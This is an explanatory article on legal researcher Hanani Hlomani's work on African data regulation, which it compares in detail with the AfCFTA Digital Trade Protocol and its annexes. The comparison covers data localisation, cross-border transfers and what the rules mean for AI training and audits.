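# Hanani Hlomani on digital trade rules, data and AI policy in Africa

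## Who is Hanani Hlomani, and what do trade rules have to do with AI?

Hanani Hlomani is a legal researcher who studies how African countries regulate data, especially data that crosses borders. He is a Research Fellow at Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, and a doctoral candidate in commercial law at the University of Cape Town (UCT). He wrote his main text on the subject with Caroline Ncube, a UCT law professor who specialises in intellectual property. They argue for letting data move more freely between African countries and against laws that keep it within national borders.

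The Conversation's *Digital trade protocol for Africa* was written while African governments were still negotiating common rules for digital trade, which they adopted in February 2024. It defines digital trade as any cross-border exchange of goods or services that digital technology makes possible, including a streamed film or a pair of shoes ordered by phone. Digital trade rules matter to AI policy because they now cover the data and machines a developer needs to train an AI system, as well as the program an official may need to see to check the result.

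### Career

Hlomani earned a law degree at the University of Fort Hare and a master's in intellectual property law at the University of Cape Town, where he then began his doctorate, according to Research ICT Africa's undated staff profile, *Hanani Hlomani*. He worked as a research assistant and law reporter for the African Legal Information Institute and the Democratic Governance and Rights Unit, among others, and advised on commercial, entertainment and intellectual property law at the consultancy AfriConsultFirm. He received a Mandela Rhodes scholarship in 2019. The profile lists privacy law, data regulation, financial technology and AI among his interests.

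His title has changed at least once. The author notes in *Information Disorders in Africa*, a January 2023 annotated bibliography by Timcke, Orembo and Hlomani, list him as a "legal researcher and consultant" at the institute. By February 2024 he was signing an article as a Research Fellow and PhD candidate. Tech Policy Press' contributor page, *Hanani Hlomani*, also describes him as both and lists his fields as general data regulation and information disorders, the researchers' term for the spread of false or misleading information. The latest date for this description is February 2024, so he may have since changed posts or finished the doctorate.

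### Publications

Hlomani co-wrote all the work discussed below, most often with Scott Timcke, a political economist who leads the institute's projects on information disorders and on AI risk.

- February 2022: Ncube and Hlomani (2022), in *Data Regulation in Africa*, a policy brief for the African Economic Research Consortium, look to European Union data law for lessons that African governments could use.
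- January 2023: the annotated bibliography with Timcke and Elizabeth Orembo collects research on misinformation in selected African countries.
- February 2023: Hlomani and Ncube (2023), in *Data Regulation in Africa*, set out the argument of the brief as a working paper, which also appeared later that year as a book chapter.
- April 2023: Timcke, Orembo and colleagues (2023), in *The Materials of Misinformation on the African Continent*, review research on the business of election interference, recommendation systems and deceptive design.
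- 2023: Hlomani and Timcke (2023), in *Data governance in Zimbabwe*, question a law that combines cybersecurity with data protection, and raise the worry that the state could use it against civil rights online.
- 2023: Hlomani, Orembo and colleagues (2023), in *Policy reinforcements to counter information disorder in the African context*, trace part of the problem to governments that do not share information with the public.
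- 2023 or 2024: Timcke and Hlomani's 70-page report on AI and elections, which the institute summarises in Research ICT Africa's *decoding the ballot*, ties AI's effect on African democracy to how governments oversee it. The suggested citation gives February 2023, but the institute's researchers were still calling the report recent a year later, so 2024 is the likelier date.
- February 2024: Timcke and Hlomani (2024), in *AI and the Future of Democracy in Africa*, warn that companies and governments outside Africa are largely shaping the AI that Africans live with.

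Two concerns recur in this list, and they are in tension. Hlomani wants fewer barriers to data leaving a country in his work with Ncube, while in his work with Timcke he worries about who holds power over the technology that uses the data. Both positions can be right, since a government can let data cross its borders and still regulate what companies do with it, but only if its trade commitments allow that regulation.

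Research ICT Africa has continued to work on trade. Its publications tagged *African Continental Free Trade Area* include a November 2025 brief on "policy autonomy" in digital trade and a February 2026 brief on data governance and AI in partnerships between Africa and India. Its *digital trade* tag includes a report on how far rules for cross-border data in Africa align with the continental trade agreement. These titles are evidence of the institute's interests, but not of Hlomani's own views.

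### One text, three versions

Publication dates matter when citing Hlomani and Ncube. The brief of February 2022 lists Ncube first, and the working paper of February 2023 lists Hlomani first. Both abstracts discuss the free flow of data, open data (data that anyone may use and reuse) and cybersecurity, with the European Union as the comparison. The 2023 chapter is in an edited book on data governance in Africa.

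The publication dates are misleading, though. The authors give October 2021 as their time of writing, and the project behind the book held its online policy forum that November. The chapter includes some later material, such as the entry into force in 2023 of the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection. But it still describes Kenya's data protection regulations as drafts and the continent's digital trade rules as an "e-commerce protocol" that governments are negotiating.

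Governments adopted that protocol, under a new name, in February 2024. Hlomani and Ncube were writing in late 2021, so they could say what they hoped the negotiators would agree, but nothing in their 2023 text is praise or criticism of the final rules. ChatGPT was released a year after they wrote, which may be one reason they mention AI only in passing.

### The two trade bodies and the basic terms

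The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) is an agreement that aims to create a single African market, which Brookings' *Realizing Africa's digital trade potential under the AfCFTA* puts at 1.5 billion people. The agreement took effect in May 2019 and has 49 member countries. Its Digital Trade Protocol sets the rules for digital trade. A country bound by the agreement or one of its protocols is called a State Party.

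The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees trade rules for more than 160 members, including most African countries. In 2019, some of those members began the Joint Initiative on E-commerce, a series of talks on digital trade rules.

A cross-border data flow is the transfer of data from one country to another for storage, processing or use. This happens, for example, when a phone in Accra saves a copy of a photograph to a server in Europe. Most people set off dozens of these transfers a day without noticing.

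Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country it comes from. In 2011 Nigeria's central bank ordered that domestic card payments go through a switch (the computer system that passes a payment from one bank to another) inside Nigeria. Under that rule, a card payment at a Lagos supermarket may not go through a switch in London.

Lawyers also divide data by whether it can be traced to a person. The definition of personal data in the African Union's *Protocol to the AfCFTA Agreement on Digital Trade* covers information about someone whom it identifies "directly or indirectly". A customer's phone number is personal data, while a rainfall reading is non-personal data. The word "indirectly" makes the two kinds harder to separate, because a list of taxi trips without names can still identify a passenger once somebody matches the pick-up points to home addresses.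 This difficulty matters for AI developers, whose training sets often mix the two. Hlomani and Ncube count AI among the sources of non-personal data.

Policy space is the freedom a government keeps to regulate after it has accepted international commitments. Suppose a health ministry wants hospitals to keep patients' scans on servers in the country. The ministry can issue that rule unless the government has promised its trading partners not to require local storage, in which case the ministry must first find an exception in the agreement that covers medical records.

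Rich countries care about this freedom too. In late October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for four proposals in the e-commerce talks among WTO members to keep policy space for itself. The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up, welcomed the decision in a statement listed under South Centre's *Digital Trade*, and saw it as vindicating what governments in the Global South had argued for seven years. The phrase "policy space" is also in the subtitle of IISD's *Data and Digital Trade Law* (2026), a report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank in Winnipeg. Timcke and Hlomani use it once in their 2024 article, among the things an analyst of AI in Africa has to consider, but they do not connect it to trade agreements.

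### Three routes from a trade agreement to AI

A trade agreement is a set of promises between governments about how they will treat each other's goods, services and companies. The promises constrain what trade law calls "measures". The protocol defines that term very broadly, to cover any action by a State Party, from a law down to an administrative decision or a practice. Under that definition, a country's AI policy could fall within the protocol's reach even if the country had no AI act, and a letter from a regulator to one company would probably be enough.

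If a government breaks a promise, the other governments can complain. Companies generally cannot bring a case themselves and have to persuade their own government to do it. A ministry may also drop a plan early because its lawyers expect a complaint, which would make it hard for outsiders to see that a trade rule had any effect.

Take an invented case. A lender in Nairobi wants software that predicts which applicants in Kenya, Ghana and Zambia will repay a loan.

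The software has to learn from examples, so the lender needs past repayment records from all three countries in one place. The relevant trade rules are those on cross-border data flows. If Ghana forbids financial records to leave, the lender must train the software without them, and it will probably assess Ghanaians less accurately than Kenyans. A trade rule that obliges Ghana to let the records leave would solve the lender's problem. It would also take away a tool Ghana might want to use to protect borrowers or keep valuable data for its own firms.

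Training can also require specialised processors, which a small company usually rents in somebody else's data centre, often abroad. A government may order that certain data stay on machines inside its territory, and a trade agreement may forbid such orders or allow them only for stated reasons. This is separate from whether data may leave, since a country could let copies travel freely and still require a bank to run its systems on local machines. Such an order could end the project for a lender whose home country has few suitable processors, but a government that hopes to attract data centres may see it as industrial policy.

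The last route concerns inspection. Suppose women in Zambia complain that the software turns them down more often than men with the same income, and the regulator wants to inspect it. Many digital trade agreements contain a source code rule, which stops governments demanding a program's source code (the instructions as programmers write them) as a condition of market access. Companies want this rule because a government that obtains the code might pass it to a local competitor. How much the regulator can still ask for depends on the rule's exceptions. As Kugler (2024) explains in *The AfCFTA Digital Protocol*, one of the African protocol's eight annexes deals with the criteria for "legitimate public reasons" to require disclosure, and another deals with cross-border data transfers. State Parties were still negotiating the annexes when Kugler wrote in October 2024, and the African Union adopted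 them in February 2025, according to Brookings.

An inspector of a modern AI system would also need more than its source code. Much of the system's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers the software adjusts as it learns, and from the records it learned from. A regulator could read every line of the lender's code and still not find out why the software refuses women. So it matters a good deal whether a given agreement protects only the code or the rest of the system as well.

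This third route is close to Hlomani's own work. According to Research ICT Africa's summary of their report, he and Timcke recommend independent audits of the AI systems that officials use in elections, with access for civil society groups to examine algorithms and data. If a foreign company supplies such a system, a source code rule could affect how much of it auditors may examine. The recommendations in the summary do not mention trade law, and in the text with Ncube, Hlomani treats the movement and storage of data as matters of cost, security and growth. Neither work contains a warning that trade commitments might restrict what an AI regulator can do.

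## Why does Hlomani argue against data localisation?

Hlomani thinks data localisation costs African businesses money without making anyone's data safer. He and Ncube wrote with a common African market in mind, where a trader in Accra could serve customers in Dakar without paying for a second computer system there. They want governments to let data cross borders by default and to name the exceptions.

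### The argument

Hlomani and Ncube conclude from European policy that data has little value while it stays in one place. A firm that combines sales records from five countries can spot a pattern that no single country's records would reveal. They expect consumers to get a wider choice of goods and workers to find remote jobs with foreign employers. Small companies could sell abroad as soon as they have a website, and governments could run public services more cheaply.

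Localisation reduces this gain and raises costs. A company that operates in several countries has to pay for storage and processing in each of them, including capacity it does not need, and it may lose access to cheaper or better services elsewhere. A bank can absorb these costs, but they may keep a start-up from entering a second country, so a rule that applies equally to everyone can favour large firms.

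Hlomani and co-authors call it a fallacy that data is safer at home, a belief many governments use to defend localisation. They argue that data's safety depends on strong encryption and good defences around the data centre. Someone who breaks in over the internet does not need to be in the same country as the server. Large cloud companies can also afford security specialists whom many African organisations lack, so data may well be safer with them.

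This argument is convincing about hackers, but the authors also claim that the free movement of data itself makes security problems less likely, and that countries with open policies have ended up with better security and higher revenues. They cite no study for either claim. A server's location can also affect which country's courts can order a company to hand over data, and encryption does not protect the data if the company holds the key.

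The authors also find that most African governments have neglected non-personal data, although about 24 of Africa's 55 countries had some form of personal data protection in 2020, by the count they use. This matters because data without names can still count as personal. In *Breyer*, the European Union's top court ruled that it does if somebody could identify the person with extra details from a third party. Without a separate legal category for non-personal data, a cautious company will probably treat everything as personal.

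### The proposals

Hlomani and Ncube therefore want separate, lighter rules for non-personal data. They also want governments to adopt open data standards, which are shared formats for publishing data. Their example is the General Transit Feed Specification, a format from Google in which transport agencies publish timetables that any journey-planning app can read. A small company can use it to build an app for several cities without converting each city's files.

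For personal data, they propose better enforcement. Each country should have a data protection authority able to investigate and prosecute cross-border breaches. Governments should also sign mutual assistance agreements, guaranteeing similar protection and promising to pursue cross-border cybercrime. If a Kenyan's records leaked in Ghana, Ghanaian authorities would then have a duty to act.

Hlomani and Ncube's other proposal is data specificity, which means that a country specifies which kinds of data may move freely and which may not. They spend only three sentences on it, but it changes their position considerably. A country that decides medical records may not move freely has a localisation rule, and they would apparently accept it. Their objection is to broad rules that keep data in the country regardless of its kind.

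### Nine countries

The paper surveys nine African countries to show how governments restrict data. The table gives the rules as the paper described them, mostly as of 2021.

| Country | Main rules in the survey |
|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | Companies need the regulator's approval to process personal data outside ECOWAS, the West African economic bloc (2013) |
| Ghana | A draft rule would send all domestic payments through a system that the central bank owns (2018); payment companies need local owners and directors for a licence (2019) |
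| Kenya | Companies need consent to send sensitive data abroad and must prove that it will have equal protection there (2019); draft rules add local servers and copies (2021) |
| Nigeria | Domestic card payments must go through a local switch (2011); telecoms and data companies must host customer data in the country (2015) |
| Rwanda | Critical government data must stay in the national data centre (2012) |
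| Senegal | The president announced that all government data would move to a new state data centre (2021) |
| South Africa | The central bank stopped banks moving domestic card transactions to international payment networks (2018); personal data may leave only on conditions such as consent (in full force 2021) |
| Egypt | Personal data may leave only with a permit, and only for countries with adequate protection (2020) |
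| Angola | Companies must notify the data protection authority before sending personal data abroad (2011) |

These rules differ widely. Nigeria's are localisation in the plain sense. Rwanda and Senegal are mostly deciding where to keep the government's own files, as any large customer might. Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt and Angola let companies send personal data abroad once they meet certain conditions. One common condition is "adequacy", which means the destination protects personal data about as well as the home country does.

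Hlomani and Ncube acknowledge the difference when they discuss South Africa's privacy act. They write that its conditions are not explicit localisation, but that officials could interpret them so strictly that the effect is the same. That worry is fair, since a company can't get a permit if nobody is there to issue it. Angola passed its law in 2011 but set up the authority only in 2019, so for eight years a company that wanted to obey had nobody to notify. But Hlomani and Ncube found no significant enforcement in Angola, and a rule that nobody enforces probably stops few transfers. Counting such conditions as localisation makes it look more common in Africa than it is.

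### Rwanda, Kenya and South Africa

The survey's one example of a large penalty is from Rwanda. Hlomani and Ncube report that in 2017 the telecoms regulator fined MTN, a South African mobile operator, US$8.5 million for keeping Rwandan customer data in Uganda and running its IT services abroad. But the regulator's spokesman cited directives against hosting IT services outside Rwanda and did not mention customer data, according to The EastAfrican's *Rwanda slaps $8.5m fine on MTN* (2017). MTN had brought its Rwandan business into a regional IT hub in Uganda, and it admitted the breach at a hearing. It had gone ahead despite a warning, according to the regulator's statement in Ghana Business News' *Rwanda authorities impose $8.5m fine on MTN for breach of regulations* (2017).

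The case supports the argument about cost, because a shared hub saves money in the way the authors expect free data flows to. It is weaker evidence for their suggestion that fines of this size may put off investors, because the regulator was punishing a company that had defied a direct order. The fine also came to about two dollars for each of MTN's more than four million subscribers in Rwanda.

Kenya's 2021 draft regulations covered personal data that an organisation processes to produce a public good. The organisation would have had to use a server in Kenya and keep at least one copy of the data there, and Vellum's *A note on the Data Protection (General) Regulations* lists both requirements. The final rules, in force since January 2022, are milder. Under regulation 26 of Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations*, the organisation can either process the data in Kenya or keep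 a copy there. The final rules also replace the vague term "public good" with a list of purposes of "strategic interest" to the state, including identity registers, elections, public finances, basic education and health care. A clinic in Kisumu may therefore run its patient records on a foreign cloud service if it keeps a working copy in Kenya, though it will probably pay for storage twice.

South Africa's 2021 draft policy on data and cloud computing went much further. The government proposed to keep all data classed as critical information infrastructure inside the country. It also wanted a local copy of citizens' data for law enforcement, and it declared data generated in South Africa to be the country's property, wherever the technology company was based. Taken literally, that would have given the country a claim to private businesses' data, such as their sales figures.

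The final version, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *National Policy on Data and Cloud* (2024), drops most of this. Only government data that concerns national security and sovereignty has to stay on machines in South Africa. The section on cross-border transfers no longer includes the local copy requirement or the claim of ownership, and officials now warn that restrictions on data flows can hurt business. The government has also moved away from a single state-owned data centre for all its departments, as Ndlovu (2024) reported in *State scraps plan for own cloud data centres*.

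So both governments ended up closer to data specificity than they began. Hlomani and Ncube's published work cannot have caused this in Kenya, because the final rules took effect a month before their policy brief came out. African governments are also starting to make common rules for particular kinds of data. In October 2026 they validated a framework for "sovereign" control of health data that also provides for secure sharing, according to allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026). The framework must still go through the African Union's policy process.

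### The European model

Hlomani and Ncube's model is the European Union, which relies on two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets conditions for using personal data, and in return member states may not block the movement of that data within the Union on privacy grounds. Regulation 2018/1807 covers all other electronic data. Hlomani and Ncube say its main aim is to let companies store and process this data anywhere in the Union. It is also meant to make switching between cloud providers easier and to keep security duties in place when data crosses a border. Public authorities keep their right of access even if the data is in another member state, which gives a regulator much of what it might otherwise seek from local storage.

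Hlomani and Ncube also approve of the EU spreading its data law over several acts, because legislators can then amend one without disturbing the rest. But in November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) listed Regulation 2018/1807 for repeal. The aim is to combine the rules on non-personal data and open data in a single Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. *Digital Omnibus Update*, a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, attributes the change to overlaps and inconsistent definitions among the existing laws. It also says the merger would keep the ban on localisation within the Union, the part that matters most to Hlomani and Ncube.

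A bigger problem with the comparison to Africa is that the EU freed data inside a bloc. A Portuguese company can send customer records to a Polish data centre because both countries apply the same regulation and answer to the same court. The GDPR sets its own adequacy and consent conditions for data leaving the EU. Hlomani and Ncube want data to move freely across Africa "and across the globe", but the European example supports only free movement within Africa.

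Their own survey shows the difficulty. It lists Côte d'Ivoire's law as a localisation law, although the country requires approval only when personal data leaves the West African bloc, which is roughly the European design on a smaller scale. ECDPM, a European think tank that works on relations with Africa, has since supported the narrower case for free movement of data within Africa. It argues that the continental market and AI development both depend on sharing data across African borders, and that some governments' localisation rules conflict with policies they have agreed together.

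### The Malabo Convention

The Malabo Convention is the nearest African equivalent to the EU's common law. Its parties agree to adopt principles for handling personal data, such as consent, accuracy and confidentiality, and to give people the right to see and correct their records. They also agree to pass cybercrime laws and set up institutions to respond to attacks. But Hlomani and Ncube point out that its privacy rules do not cover non-personal data, and that it only encourages governments to give each other legal assistance.

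The convention took nine years to enter into force, in June 2023, and most African countries have still not ratified it. The African Union (2024) lists 16 ratifications among 55 countries as of July that year. Of the nine countries in the survey, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Rwanda and Senegal had ratified it, Nigeria and South Africa had only signed it, and Kenya and Egypt had done neither. The total was still 16 in October 2025, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025), which attributes the slow progress to the convention's design. The convention covers electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity in one treaty, while most African governments have passed separate laws on the last two. The campaign group Youth Democracy Cohort gives a figure of 20 ratifications for 2026.

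Kenya's Cabinet approved the convention in 2025, but the National Assembly had still not done so in September 2026 (Naliaka, *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*, 2026). One cause of the delay is a common belief that Kenya's own laws are more modern. In allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues that treaties alone cannot get evidence to investigators quickly or make police forces work together. That is a problem for Hlomani and Ncube's argument, which relies on mutual assistance to make free data flows safe.

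### The evidence for the benefits

None of the paper's figures measures what an African country would gain from freer data flows. The two most striking, 730 million hours of travel time and €20 billion in labour costs that companies could save with real-time traffic data, come from a post about European investment on Medium, a blogging site. The estimate of US$82 billion for online freelance work in 2018 is a worldwide total from a staffing industry analyst. Most of the section on benefits relies on a publication by GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, and operators with regional IT hubs have an obvious interest in freer data flows.

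The benefits could still be real. A small software company in Lusaka, for example, would probably not be better off paying for servers in four countries. But a government weighing cheaper cloud services against the hope of a local data-centre industry needs to know how large the gain would be and who would get it, and that information is missing. Kimumwe describes a project by CIPESA, an African technology policy organisation, to gather evidence with researchers in Cameroon, Ghana, South Africa and Uganda. The project is meant to show the benefits of free data flows and address governments' fears, so people with less of a stake in the results will need to check them.

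### The case for localisation

A government may want data kept at home even if, as Hlomani and Ncube argue, it is no safer there. They write that most African countries with localisation laws justify them on security grounds, but their survey also includes other motives. Senegal's president hoped to strengthen "digital sovereignty", and an Egyptian minister presented the country's privacy law as a way to support a local data-centre industry.

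South African officials made a much fuller case in the 2021 draft. Most of the world's data centres are in North America, Europe and Asia, so data from Africa mostly ends up abroad, where technology companies make money from it through advertising. These companies may have no office in South Africa, which makes them hard to tax. Officials also wanted a copy of the data kept where the police could access it. They argued that because data was now central to the economy, the state should take a larger part in collecting and analysing it, so that everyone living in South Africa could benefit.

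Hlomani and Ncube have a good answer to the argument that police need data stored locally. A government can oblige a company to produce data wherever the company keeps it, as in the European model, and can ask other governments for help through mutual assistance agreements. Their argument about encryption also weakens the case for a local copy, because police cannot read an encrypted copy in Pretoria without the key. But a foreign company or government may refuse to help. Kenya's final rules offer a possible compromise by letting the minister require local processing or a local copy when an organisation has failed to deal with a breach abroad and obstructs the investigation. This makes localisation a penalty for not cooperating and spares other organisations the cost.

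The authors do not discuss tax. A local copy of customer records would probably not help a tax authority much, because the authority needs to know what a company earned in the country and from which activities, as the South African draft acknowledges.

Hlomani and Ncube care about local firms that use data, which gain from cheap foreign services and open standards, whereas localisation is supposed to help local firms that store it. But the South African officials observed that international technology companies own the storage inside Africa too, so a local storage rule might send more business to those companies.

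The remaining concern is sovereignty, which the authors address with data specificity: a government keeps control over the data that matters most to it and lets the rest leave the country. But they give no test for deciding which data that is, so a government could name every kind of data and still claim to be specific. They hoped the negotiators of the continental protocol would agree on common principles for governing data, which might have supplied such a test.

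## Does the AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol do what Hlomani asked for?

Within Africa, the Digital Trade Protocol mostly does what Hlomani asked for. It makes free movement of data the default between the countries that join it, and a government that blocks a transfer needs a good reason. Hlomani and Ncube also wanted governments to let data go to Europe, America or Asia, but the protocol does not require that. It is not yet in force, so no government has to follow it.

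### From mandate to ratification

African heads of state called for talks on e-commerce in February 2020, according to the preamble of the African Union's *Protocol to the Agreement Establishing the African Continental Free Trade Area*. Detailed negotiations began in 2022, according to TradeMark Africa's *The African Union Adopts the AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol*. Hlomani and Ncube published their proposals before the final text existed, so they did not make the comparison below.

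The African Union's Assembly adopted the protocol on 18 February 2024 and its eight annexes a year later (Chitongo 2026, *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol*). The protocol takes effect 30 days after the 22nd country deposits its ratification. On 5 December 2026 the African Union's public treaty register showed neither a date of entry into force nor a list of ratifications, so there is no official count of how many countries have ratified it.

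Other evidence suggests that the number is low. Nigeria's cabinet approved ratification in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria approved ratification of Protocol to Agreement Establishing African Continental Free Trade*, but a cabinet decision counts only once the government deposits the document. In July 2026 a forum in Lagos put faster ratification first among its eight demands, according to the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026). Two months later AfCFTA officials were still hoping that Ghana and Kenya would help them get the "first ratifications" of its key protocols, according to Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026). Those protocols probably include this one.

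Creamer Media's *AfCFTA shifts from treaty architecture to operational trade system amid persistent frictions* (2026) reports 49 ratifications, but these are for the main AfCFTA agreement, not the digital protocol. The University of Cape Town's *Trade Talks Africa* (2026) reports that 22 countries are "yet to sign" the digital protocol, which looks like a confused reference to the ratification threshold.

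Governments have five years after the protocol enters into force to bring their laws into line with it. Even if the 22nd country ratified it before the end of 2026, a country could keep its present rules until early 2032.

### The rules on data

Article 20 of the African Union's text of the protocol obliges State Parties to let companies transfer data, including personal data, across borders to conduct digital trade. Article 22 bars governments from requiring a company from another State Party to use or locate servers in their territory as a condition of doing business there. Governments must also "encourage and support" data centres in their countries, so they can subsidise local storage but generally cannot require it.

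Both articles have the same exception, which allows a government to break the rule for a legitimate public policy objective or to protect essential security interests. Its measure must not discriminate arbitrarily, be disguised trade protection, or restrict data more than the objective requires. If a ministry bans payment records from leaving the country to prevent leaks, and encryption would prevent them equally well, the ban probably goes too far. Kugler traces the exception's wording to the WTO's agreements on goods and services.

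Article 21 requires every State Party to have a law protecting the personal data of people who trade online. Such a law would be new for some of them. Kugler cites a United Nations count in which 33 of 54 African countries had one and ten had none.

The articles leave much of the detail to the annex on data transfers in the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Annexes* (2025). The annex counts any "prohibition, condition, restriction, or limitation" as a restriction, even if it is only an administrative practice. It also requires national privacy laws to include limits on the purposes for which companies use data, a right for people to see and correct their records, and a duty to report serious breaches.

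The annex adds two exceptions. A country may restrict transfers to a State Party that lacks a privacy law of this kind, and it may restrict transfers of sensitive personal data, such as health, financial and biometric records.

The bans on restricting transfers and on requiring local servers cover only companies from another State Party, so Ghana could apparently still order a purely Ghanaian company to keep its data in Ghana. But the definition of a protected company does not require African owners. An American cloud provider's Kenyan subsidiary could probably rely on the rules in Ghana if it had substantial operations in Kenya. Kugler reports that some critics already fear the protocol will help foreign technology companies keep their dominance in Africa.

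### Transfers out of Africa

Published summaries differ on whether the duty to allow transfers covers data leaving the continent. Franziska Sucker wrote in The Conversation in 2024 that it does. *Data Governance and Digital Trust*, a set of training slides from the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), describes rules for transfers among AfCFTA members.

The protocol requires State Parties to allow data transfers only to one another. Sucker's reading was reasonable when she wrote, because Article 20 names no destination and on its own could cover a transfer from Lagos to Dublin. But the article is "subject to" the annex, which had not yet been adopted then. The AfCFTA Secretariat's text of the annex defines cross-border transfers as those "across the jurisdictions of State Parties", and its ban on restrictions covers transfers between State Parties' territories. The annexes are an integral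 part of the protocol, so these limits apply to Article 20. If Nigeria and Ghana had both ratified, Nigeria would have to let data go to Ghana but not to Ireland.

The rule on servers complicates this slightly, because it does not specify where the alternative server must be. Kenya could not normally require a Ghanaian company to use a server in Nairobi, whether the company preferred one in Accra or in Frankfurt. But Kenya could restrict the transfer of the data to Frankfurt, which would have much the same effect.

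Data might also leave Africa in two stages, such as from Kenya to Ghana and then to the United States. The annex requires the recipient to get consent from the person concerned or a regulator before passing on personal data. It has no such rule for non-personal data, so whether Kenyan rainfall records could be sent on from Ghana would depend largely on Ghana's law.

### The 2023 proposals compared

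Hlomani and Ncube wanted data to move freely by default, with named exceptions, and the Protocol would allow this between State Parties. Its broad definition of a restriction also addresses their worry about strict conditions that work like localisation. Egypt would have to justify its permits, and Côte d'Ivoire its approvals, when they hold up a transfer to another State Party.

The protocol could have changed the MTN case, in which Rwanda fined the South African operator for using an IT hub in Uganda. If all three countries had been bound by it, Rwanda would have had to show that local servers were necessary for a legitimate purpose, and South Africa could have challenged the fine. MTN might first have had to prove that its Rwandan business counted as a company from another State Party.

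The protocol would not affect other rules in their survey. It does not apply to information that a state holds or to government procurement, so Rwanda and Senegal could keep government files in national data centres.

The result is worse for non-personal data. Hlomani and Ncube asked for separate, lighter rules. The AfCFTA Secretariat's text defines non-personal data separately but applies the same transfer rule and general exceptions to it as to personal data. The requirements on consent and sensitive records cover only personal data, so the rules for non-personal data are somewhat lighter. But a country may restrict transfers of all data to a State Party without a proper privacy law. A government could therefore block transfers of soil measurements because the destination doesn't protect people's names and addresses, which makes little sense.

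The annex meets their request for open data standards. It commits governments to setting them so that African researchers and entrepreneurs can use non-personal data and some personal data. Under the protocol, governments should also publish their open information in machine-readable form, but only "to the extent possible".

Data specificity, their plan for naming the exceptions, appears in the annex as the list of sensitive data. A shared list is better than 54 national ones because a company only has to check one. But its last item is any personal data whose release would harm a person's "rights, interests, or well-being", which an official could stretch to cover a customer's phone number. The exception for public policy objectives is also open-ended, since the annex only gives examples, such as public health and public order.

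The negotiators added the test that Hlomani and Ncube's proposal lacked. It lets another government argue that a restriction is broader than its purpose requires. How strict the test is will depend on the first disputes, which can't be brought until the protocol is in force.

The annex is stricter than the protocol on enforcement. Under Article 21 of the protocol, governments need only "endeavour" to set up data protection authorities, but the annex requires each of them to establish or designate one. These authorities must cooperate on cross-border violations, and the annex lists mutual legal assistance among the forms of cooperation. However, the framework for requesting help is voluntary. If a Kenyan's records leaked in Ghana, the Ghanaian authority would have a general duty to cooperate but no clear duty to act on a particular request. This is weaker than the mutual assistance agreements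 Hlomani and Ncube proposed.

The annex does give regulators an alternative to keeping a local copy of everything. A regulator or court may order a company from another State Party to hand over personal data for a specific investigation, but may not demand general access as a condition of doing business. Hlomani and Ncube's European model has a similar right of access.

### An example: chest scans from Nairobi to Accra

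Suppose the protocol is in force, and Ghana and Kenya have both ratified it. A company from Accra reads chest X-rays for clinics in Nairobi. It wants to send 50,000 scans, with the doctors' notes, to Ghana to train software that detects tuberculosis. The table shows how the rules in the African Union's protocol and the AfCFTA Secretariat's annexes would apply to the scans.

| Step | Rule | Where national law can stop it |
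|---|---|---|
| Choose the hospitals | The protocol does not cover data that a state holds (Article 3) | Kenya can refuse to release scans from public hospitals |
| Obtain scans from private clinics | The patient must receive notice, and the patient or the regulator must normally consent to the sharing (annex, Article 13) | Kenya's privacy law can block the sharing if there is no consent |
| Send the scans to Accra | Health data is sensitive, so Kenya may restrict its transfer, within limits (annex, Article 26) | Kenya can set conditions, such as comparable protection in Ghana |
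| Train on a server in Accra | Kenya may not normally require a server in Kenya (Article 22) | Kenya can require one if a legitimate objective makes it necessary |
| Rent extra processors in Europe | No duty to allow the transfer | Ghana can forbid it, and the patient or a regulator must consent before another company receives the scans |

The company's first problem is that the patients gave their scans for a diagnosis, and privacy laws under the annex must limit the use of data to the purpose it was collected for. So the company would probably need to ask their permission again before using the scans to train AI.

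The transfer to Accra is harder to judge, because Article 26 is badly drafted. The government must allow a transfer of sensitive data that is necessary for digital trade, provided certain conditions hold. These include equal protection in the receiving country, the patient's consent and the regulator's authorisation. An "or" before the last condition suggests that meeting one is enough, but a cautious regulator may ask for several. A later paragraph requires governments to allow the transfer if the patient has consented to it, so the safest option for the company is to get consent. Even then, Kenya could restrict the transfer under the general exception for public health if it could show that the restriction was necessary.

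If the patients' names were removed and nobody could identify a patient from the remaining data, even indirectly, the rules on consent and sensitive data would no longer apply. Kenya would need to use one of the other exceptions to stop the transfer. But a scan with a date, a clinic and a rare illness may still identify one person, and the doctors' notes make that more likely.

Kenya's 2022 regulations, which require either local processing or a local copy of the data, could also be an obstacle. If they covered this company, Kenya would have the five-year transition to change them before it had to justify them under Article 22.

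The last step may matter most to a small AI developer. If Accra has too few suitable processors, moving data freely between Kenya and Ghana helps the company little, and the protocol gives it no right to send the scans to a data centre in Europe.

### How far national laws match the protocol

Makumbirofa, Akello and Omar mapped the rules on data sharing across the continent in *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, a Research ICT Africa report that Hlomani did not co-write, and assessed how well those rules align with the AfCFTA. They found that most national frameworks match the trade area's commitments only loosely. Governments often put data sovereignty first, through localisation and restrictive authorisation requirements, and few national laws make good use of adequacy rules. They also found that poorly matched rules for personal and non-personal data could hold back innovation.

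They recommend stronger data protection authorities, an African approach to non-personal data and the removal of unnecessary restrictions, which is close to what Hlomani and Ncube recommend. But a study of legal frameworks provides better evidence of what regulators could block than of how often they do so.

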